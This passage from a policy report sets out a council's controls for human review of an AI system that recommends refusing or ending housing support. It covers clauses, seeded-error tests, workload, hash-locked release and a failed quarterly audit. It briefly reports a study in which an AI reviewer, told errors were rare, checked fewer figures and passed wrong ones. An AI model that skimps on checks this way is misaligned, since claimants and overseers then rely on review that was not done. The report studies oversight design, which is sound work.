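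| 6. Source material | "The reviewer opens every document in the file and calculates the household's income from the originals. If a deciding fact is missing or contradictory, the reviewer contacts the claimant before approving a refusal or termination." | Access log, calculation, note of the contact | A second qualified person repeats 93 randomly chosen reviews | At most one review with a missing step | Review manager |
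| 7. Powers | "The reviewer can accept, correct or reject the recommendation and can order payment. Only the head of housing support can change the reviewer's decision, and must record why." | Log of overrides and reversals | Time practice overrides and agreements. Read every reversal. | An override takes at most two minutes longer, and every reversal has a reason | Head of housing support |
| 8. Workload | "Each reviewer decides at most 83 cases a week. Cases above the team's limit wait, and new claims go first. A new claimant who has waited ten working days receives provisional support." | Rota, case counts, ages of waiting cases | Check every reviewer's weekly count and every case older than ten working days | 100% | Review manager |

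The duty to contact the claimant covers errors that nobody could find by reading the file. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) makes the same distinction in a simulation of American food benefits, which assumes that AI can detect a wage that a caseworker copied wrongly from a payslip, but not income from a job the applicant never mentioned. Missing facts can also favour the claimant. For example, a tenant may not have told the council about a rent increase, and neither the system nor a careful reviewer could detect it from the file.

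The weekly limit of 83 cases comes from 25 hours of reviewing at 18 minutes a case. The council found the 18 minutes by timing careful reviews. Chohlas-Wood describes reviews in an American state where experienced caseworkers looked for errors in selected parts of a case. They took under five minutes when they checked only income and about seven and a half when they checked more. The council's reviewers have to read the whole file and sometimes telephone the tenant.

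Checking every case can also wear reviewers down. In four workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating, probably in part because they had only 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants also wanted to understand the system's weaknesses, contribute something of their own and talk to colleagues. The council's reviewers make their own calculation in every case, and could meet for half an hour a week to discuss difficult ones. The workshops collected experiences and paper designs, but did not test whether such changes help people catch more errors.

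### Records, release and failure

| Clause | Exact wording | Evidence | Test | Pass mark (illustration) | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9. Record | "For every case, the log keeps the recommendation as displayed, the provisional and final decisions, a reason that cites a document, and the result of any appeal or later correction." | The log | Trace the reasons in the 93 repeated reviews to the documents | At most one reason that the tester cannot trace | Review manager |
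| 10. Release | "The reviewer approves one exact version of the notice and the payment instruction. Any later change to either of them, or to the evidence, cancels the approval." | Codes that identify the approved and released versions | Compare the codes in every case. Try to release an altered notice by every available route. | 100% match, and the system blocks every attempt | System manager |
| 11. Escalation | "A reviewer who cannot settle a case within 40 minutes passes it to the senior reviewer, who decides within two working days. A reviewer who suspects a fault in the AI system reports it the same day." | Escalation log | Check the times of every entry | 95% on time | Review manager |
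| 12. Failure | "If a refusal or termination takes effect without approval, or in an unapproved version, the council issues no more until it has closed the gap. If more than 8% of recommendations are wrong, it withdraws the AI system. If reviewers miss a mark in clause 1, every decision that the weakness could affect needs a second, separate review until they pass a retest. The council reopens past cases that the failure may have harmed." | Incident log, time of each suspension, list of reopened cases | Hold a drill twice a year, and check the records of every real incident | Suspension within four hours, full list of cases within five working days | Head of housing support. The internal auditor can also order a suspension. |

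The council can realistically withdraw the AI system only if the office can work without it. The ICO's audit toolkit suggests a fallback, such as manual processing, and an agreed period for developers to repair the system, but lists both as optional. If a decision without AI takes 30 minutes, 400 cases a week need 200 hours. Six reviewers have 150 hours, enough for 300 cases, so the backlog would grow by 100 cases a week. The council should find temporary caseworkers before it needs them, because a manager with no fallback has a strong reason to decide that the system is still good enough.

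### Setting the pass marks

Clauses 2 to 5 and clause 10 have marks of 100 per cent because a computer can check every case and block those that fail.

The catch rate in clause 1 depends on the AI system's measured error rate and on the harm its errors do. Before launch, experienced caseworkers decide a random set of past claims without seeing the system's recommendations. Suppose they find that 5 per cent of the recommended refusals and terminations are wrong. That is 20 a week. The council then decides how many wrong decisions it can tolerate after review:

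required catch rate = 1 − (tolerable wrong decisions ÷ wrong recommendations)

With a limit of three missed errors a week, the required catch rate is 1 − 3/20, or 85 per cent. Missing three a week would still harm about 156 households a year. Elected councillors should approve the limit in public, since a manager would otherwise be choosing it for them.

The council can also use the amount of harm to judge whether a limit is too loose. Suppose a wrong decision costs the tenant and the council an average of £6,000 in arrears, emergency housing and appeal work. If another reviewer costs £900 a week and the extra time prevents one wrong decision a week, the council should hire the reviewer and raise the mark to 90 per cent. It should keep raising the mark until preventing one more error would cost more than the error. Some harms, such as a child changing schools after an eviction, are hard to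 price, which is a reason to set the mark higher than the calculated level.

How the council chooses its test cases can change the measured error rate. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the accuracy of her standard configuration rose from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent, although no answers changed. A council that dropped disputed claims from its test would make its system look better than it is. Yorke also reports that the British government's AI testing framework gives an example threshold, under which reviewers must find more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs acceptable. At this council, a system just above that threshold could produce nearly 80 unacceptable recommendations a week.

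If the AI system improves until only 2 per cent of its recommendations are wrong, the formula gives a required catch rate of 62.5 per cent. The council should keep the 85 per cent mark anyway, so that claimants benefit from the improvement. *Counting the Bandages* uses a mathematical model to predict that a worker who weighs checking time against the harm from errors will check less as the AI system gets better. In the model, the work gets faster, but about as many errors are missed as before, until the system is so good that checking is no longer worth the time.

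Reviewers also need to know the system's true error rate. *Counting the Bandages* tested this with an AI reviewer checking business briefs. When the researcher told it that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of the briefs, compared with none before. People may react less strongly, but a manager who calls a new system "almost always right" risks the same effect.

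### When only four reviewers are at work

Reviewing 400 cases a week at 18 minutes each takes 120 hours. Each reviewer can spend 25 hours a week on reviews, so the work requires 4.8 reviewers. Adding 15 per cent for absence raises this to 5.5, so the council employs six.

The 200 seeded errors a quarter add about 15 cases a week, bringing the weekly total to 415. Five reviewers can decide exactly that many at 83 cases each, so the team falls behind whenever fewer than five are present.

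In a week with four reviewers, the team can decide 332 cases, and the remaining 83, one reviewer's load, have to wait. The manager may not shorten the reviews to fit them in. Spreading 100 hours over 415 cases would cut each review from 18 minutes to about 14.5, and reviewers would probably save that time by making fewer calls to tenants. The manager also should not postpone the seeded cases, because the council most needs to know its catch rate when the team is under pressure.

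Under clause 8, the four reviewers first decide the 250 recommended refusals of new claims, since those applicants have no support while they wait. They also review the 15 seeded cases, which leaves time for 67 of the 150 recommended terminations. The other 83 households keep their payments. If each receives £120 a week, the delay costs the council at most £9,960 a week, and less if some of the recommendations are wrong. The council should not reclaim this money from tenants, who did not cause the staff shortage.

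The six reviewers would clear the 83-case backlog in a week if all were present, but with 15 per cent absence an average of only 5.1 are. They can decide about eight more cases a week than arrive, so clearing the backlog would take more than ten weeks. The council therefore also needs overtime or a trained reserve, and can weigh that expense against nearly £10,000 a week in delayed terminations.

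### One case, from recommendation to notice

Ms Rowe, an invented tenant, receives £120 a week in support. The AI system reads a payment of £2,050 from her employer on a bank statement, treats it as her normal monthly wage and recommends stopping her support. Her payslip shows that £400 of the payment was back pay for earlier months. Her normal monthly wage has risen, but only to £1,650, which under the council's rules reduces her support to £104 a week.

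| Time | What happens | Notice | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:10 | The AI system recommends stopping support and drafts a notice | Version 1 | 7c1e |
| Tuesday 10:02 | The reviewer opens the file, with the recommendation hidden | | |
| Tuesday 10:14 | The reviewer records a provisional decision: continue support at £104 | | |
| Tuesday 10:15 | The system displays its recommendation | Version 1 | 7c1e |
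| Tuesday 10:20 | The reviewer rejects it, citing the payslip, then corrects and approves the notice and payment | Version 2 | a94f |
| Tuesday 11:05 | An administrator corrects the flat number, and the system cancels the approval | Version 3 | 03bd |
| Tuesday 11:30 | The reviewer reads the notice again and approves it | Version 3 | 03bd |
| Tuesday 11:31 | The system sends the notice and changes the payment | Version 3 | 03bd |

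A computer calculates each code, known as a hash, from the exact contents of the notice and the payment instruction, so changing even one character produces a different code. Real codes are much longer. The code at 11:31 matches the one the reviewer approved at 11:30, so the council can show that Ms Rowe received the approved version. The wrong first draft stays on file, but nobody can send it because it has no approval. This lock would have stopped the uncorrected draft that reached a Florida appeal court in Hopkins's example.

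The code has to cover the payment as well as the letter. Otherwise Ms Rowe could receive a correct notice while the payment system followed the original recommendation and paid her nothing. Her online account needs the same protection. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026), a proposal for releasing the work of AI systems, says a blocked claim must not remain visible in a summary or a stored copy of a page. It would also tie each approval to a type of decision, the approver's role, a fixed version and a time, so a manager's approval of the standard letter could not count as approval to stop someone's support.

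The lock does not check whether the approved decision is right. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, tested a system that publishes an AI-generated answer only if it is identical to the one approved by a second AI model. The largest version of that second model accepted 291 of 302 answers with claims the evidence did not support. The lock would then have prevented any change to those mistakes.

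An approval can also become outdated when the evidence changes but the notice does not. If Ms Rowe sends a new payslip at 11:15, the reviewer has to look at it before the system releases anything. In the software that Alpay and Alpay examined, the rule for publishing an answer compared its text with the approved text but did not check whether the evidence had changed. Clause 10 cancels the approval if either the notice or the evidence changes.

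### A quarterly test with mixed results

Over 13 weeks, the AI system made 5,200 adverse recommendations, and 4,937 refusals and terminations took effect. For clause 1, the auditor wrote 40 seeded files, ten for each type of error, and gave each file to five of the six reviewers. The auditor found the following:

| Clause | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. All seeded errors | 184 of 200 caught: 92% (interval 87% to 95%) | Yes |
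| 1. Misread income | 50 of 50 | Yes |
| 1. Another person's document | 49 of 50 | Yes |
| 1. Outdated rule | 48 of 50 | Yes |
| 1. Omitted fact | 37 of 50: 74% (interval 60% to 84%) | **No** |
| 2 to 5. Cases, qualification, independence, moment | No breach in 4,937 cases | Yes |
| 6. Source material | One unopened document in 93 reviews | Yes |
| 7. Powers | An override took six minutes longer than an agreement | **No** |
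| 8. Workload | Four reviewers in one week, nobody above the limit, and provisional support paid on time | Yes |
| 9. Record | All 93 reasons traced | Yes |
| 10. Release | All codes matched, and the system blocked 24 of 24 altered notices | Yes |
| 11. Escalation | 52 of 54 on time: 96% | Yes |
| 12. Failure | The drill took three hours | Yes |

The control failed. The head of housing support could point to ten clauses out of twelve and an overall catch rate of 92 per cent, but perfect timestamps do not help a tenant who lost support because the system left out a fact. The result for omissions is also too poor to be bad luck, since the whole interval lies below 85 per cent. (The intervals should be somewhat wider, because reviewers saw the same files.)

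Clause 12 now requires a second, separate review of every decision that an omission could affect. Nobody can tell from a recommendation that a fact is missing from it, so the requirement covers all 400 cases. If the reviewers had missed outdated rules instead, the council could have picked out the cases that depended on those rules. With everyone present, the six reviewers have 150 hours a week, exactly enough to review the 250 recommended refusals twice. The council therefore stops no existing support until the reviewers pass a retest. Each week's terminations could cost the council up to £18,000 for every week they are delayed, which is a good reason to let the auditor, rather than the head of housing support, decide whether the control has passed.

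Withdrawing the AI system could make decisions worse if reviewers overlook the same facts when they work alone. The part of the competence test without AI can show whether they do. If reviewers catch no more omissions alone, they need a better method of reading files, such as the list of supporting facts suggested for asylum caseworkers.

The slow override may be part of the cause, because a reviewer who finds an omitted fact has to type it into a separate form. The test cannot prove this, but the form is easy to simplify. The retest uses 50 new omissions, and reviewers must catch at least 48 to put the whole confidence interval for the catch rate above 85 per cent.

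The council must also look for people it has already harmed. If a quarter of the system's errors are omissions, the system made about 65 omissions in 13 weeks. Reviewers who miss 26 per cent of these would have wrongly refused or stopped support for about 17 households. The council does not know which households these are, but it can start with tenants who now face eviction, then reopen the files containing a document that neither the recommendation nor the reviewer cited. It should also write to everyone who lost or failed to get support that quarter and offer a new review.

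The published result should include more than the word "failed". Yorke suggests a short record of the system's version and settings, the cases tested and excluded, the results, the rule for human review and the events that trigger action. She has not tested whether such a record helps, but recording the settings would still be worthwhile. In her experiment, changing them altered between 5.0 and 11.6 per cent of the answers while accuracy barely changed, compared with 2.8 per cent when she ran the same settings again. She made those repeat runs five months later, so some of the difference may have another cause. After a change of settings, the council's system could be as accurate as before and still refuse different people, so the council should measure the system's errors again.

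### Adapting the control

**Low stakes.** Suppose the council also uses AI to forward emails to the right department. *Counting the Bandages* gives a formula for the error rate below which checking costs more time than it saves:

threshold = time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of fixing a found one)

If checking whether an email is misdirected takes one minute, fixing an error takes two and missing one loses 40, the threshold error rate is 1 ÷ 38, or about 2.6 per cent. The council would need 113 checked emails in a row without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the system's error rate is below that threshold. After that, an occasional sample is enough. The formula counts only time, so it is unsuitable for refusals.

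Stakes can also differ between people. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO's draft guidance uses the example of freezing a bank account, which may affect some customers significantly and others hardly at all. The guidance encourages organisations to give everyone the legal safeguards unless they can reliably tell the two groups apart. A council that wants to call a £5 deduction minor would likewise have to give every claimant the safeguards unless it could reliably tell whom the deduction would affect significantly.

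An agency with a very high volume, such as 40,000 adverse recommendations a week, would need 12,000 review hours and 480 reviewers, before any allowance for absence. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) offers a way to have people check as few decisions as possible while limiting the share of the AI system's errors that go uncorrected. But it assumes that a checked decision is always right. If 95 per cent of the errors reach a reviewer and reviewers catch 85 per cent of those, 19 per cent of all the errors go uncorrected instead of 5 per cent.

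Doing fewer checks may not save work. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation* (2026) ran simulations on past transaction data in which software decided on its own only where recent checks had shown that it was reliable. In one dataset, people reviewed 23.2 per cent of all transactions when 10 per cent of the automated decisions were audited, but 27.0 per cent when only 5 per cent were audited, because there was too little evidence to automate more.

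Selective checking suits errors that cost the agency money. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, choosing food-benefit cases by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI warnings about specific errors, although he assumed a level of accuracy for those warnings. From October 2027, American states will have to pay part of the benefits if their payment error rate is 6 per cent or more. The rate is calculated from a sample of households that receive benefits, so it leaves out households that were wrongly refused. An agency that uses such a rate to choose which cases to review could meet its target while overlooking the people who most need a review.

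A small housing charity with one qualified reviewer and ten adverse recommendations a week needs only three hours of reviewing, but nobody else can cover for the reviewer or test their work. Langer and colleagues point out that uncertainty about oversight rules burdens small businesses without a compliance department most. The charity can reduce the problem by having the qualified person decide every claim without AI before the system warns of possible mistakes. At 30 minutes a claim, this takes five hours a week, two more than reviewing. The charity holds refusals while that person is away. Five such charities could cover for each other's reviewers during holidays and share test files. If each tested ten seeded errors a quarter, together they would have 200 results after a year.

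The ICO's toolkit tells organisations to check that outside reviewers work at the right stages and as instructed. If the council outsources review, it would also need to own the logs and seed the test errors itself. It would need to pay by the hour, because Medicare's contractors show what can go wrong when a company earns more from denials. Outside reviewers need the power to order payment without asking the council first. The AI system's supplier should not provide them, because each override would be evidence against its own product. Every record needs the individual reviewer's name, so that the council can find and reopen all of a reviewer's cases if that person turns out to be careless.

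### When review is the wrong safeguard

Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much to leave to software: the consequences of a mistake, whether someone can reverse it, how quickly a decision is needed, how easily someone can check the decision, and whether anyone might try to deceive the system. He presents his main claims as hypotheses that still need testing, but the criteria help separate housing support, where mistakes are serious and hard to undo, from decisions that need a different safeguard.

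A fixed rule is better than an AI system with human review when the answer follows from one or two facts. If support is available only to tenants in the council's area, software can compare the address with a list of streets. An AI system would add errors, and a reviewer would only repeat the comparison. According to Inside Privacy, under the ICO's draft the law on automated decisions does not cover systems that merely apply rules set by a human, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type. A fixed rule is less suitable when there are many exceptions, and tenants still need a quick way to correct a wrong address.

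Full automation with a right to appeal suits decisions that are numerous, small and easy to reverse, such as charging a reminder fee that the council can refund. Suppose software makes 10,000 such decisions a week and gets 1 per cent, or 100, wrong. If a fifth of the people affected appeal successfully, 80 mistakes a week remain. The council can accept this for a £3 fee if it also checks a random sample of decisions and refunds everyone affected by the same fault, but it could not accept wrongly stopping 80 people's rent payments. In the UK, the legal safeguards also apply if the decision is significant.

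The council would sometimes do better without AI. Unaided decisions would take 200 hours a week and reviews take 120, so the system saves 80 hours before testing. The seeded cases, their preparation and the 93 repeated reviews take about nine hours a week, which leaves a saving of 71. If careful review took 28 minutes instead of 18, the saving would fall to about four hours, too little to justify the software and the risk of new errors. The council would also do better without AI if reviewers failed the retest and nobody could find a method that works. It could then let the system recommend only payments, and have caseworkers decide every possible refusal or termination from the documents alone.
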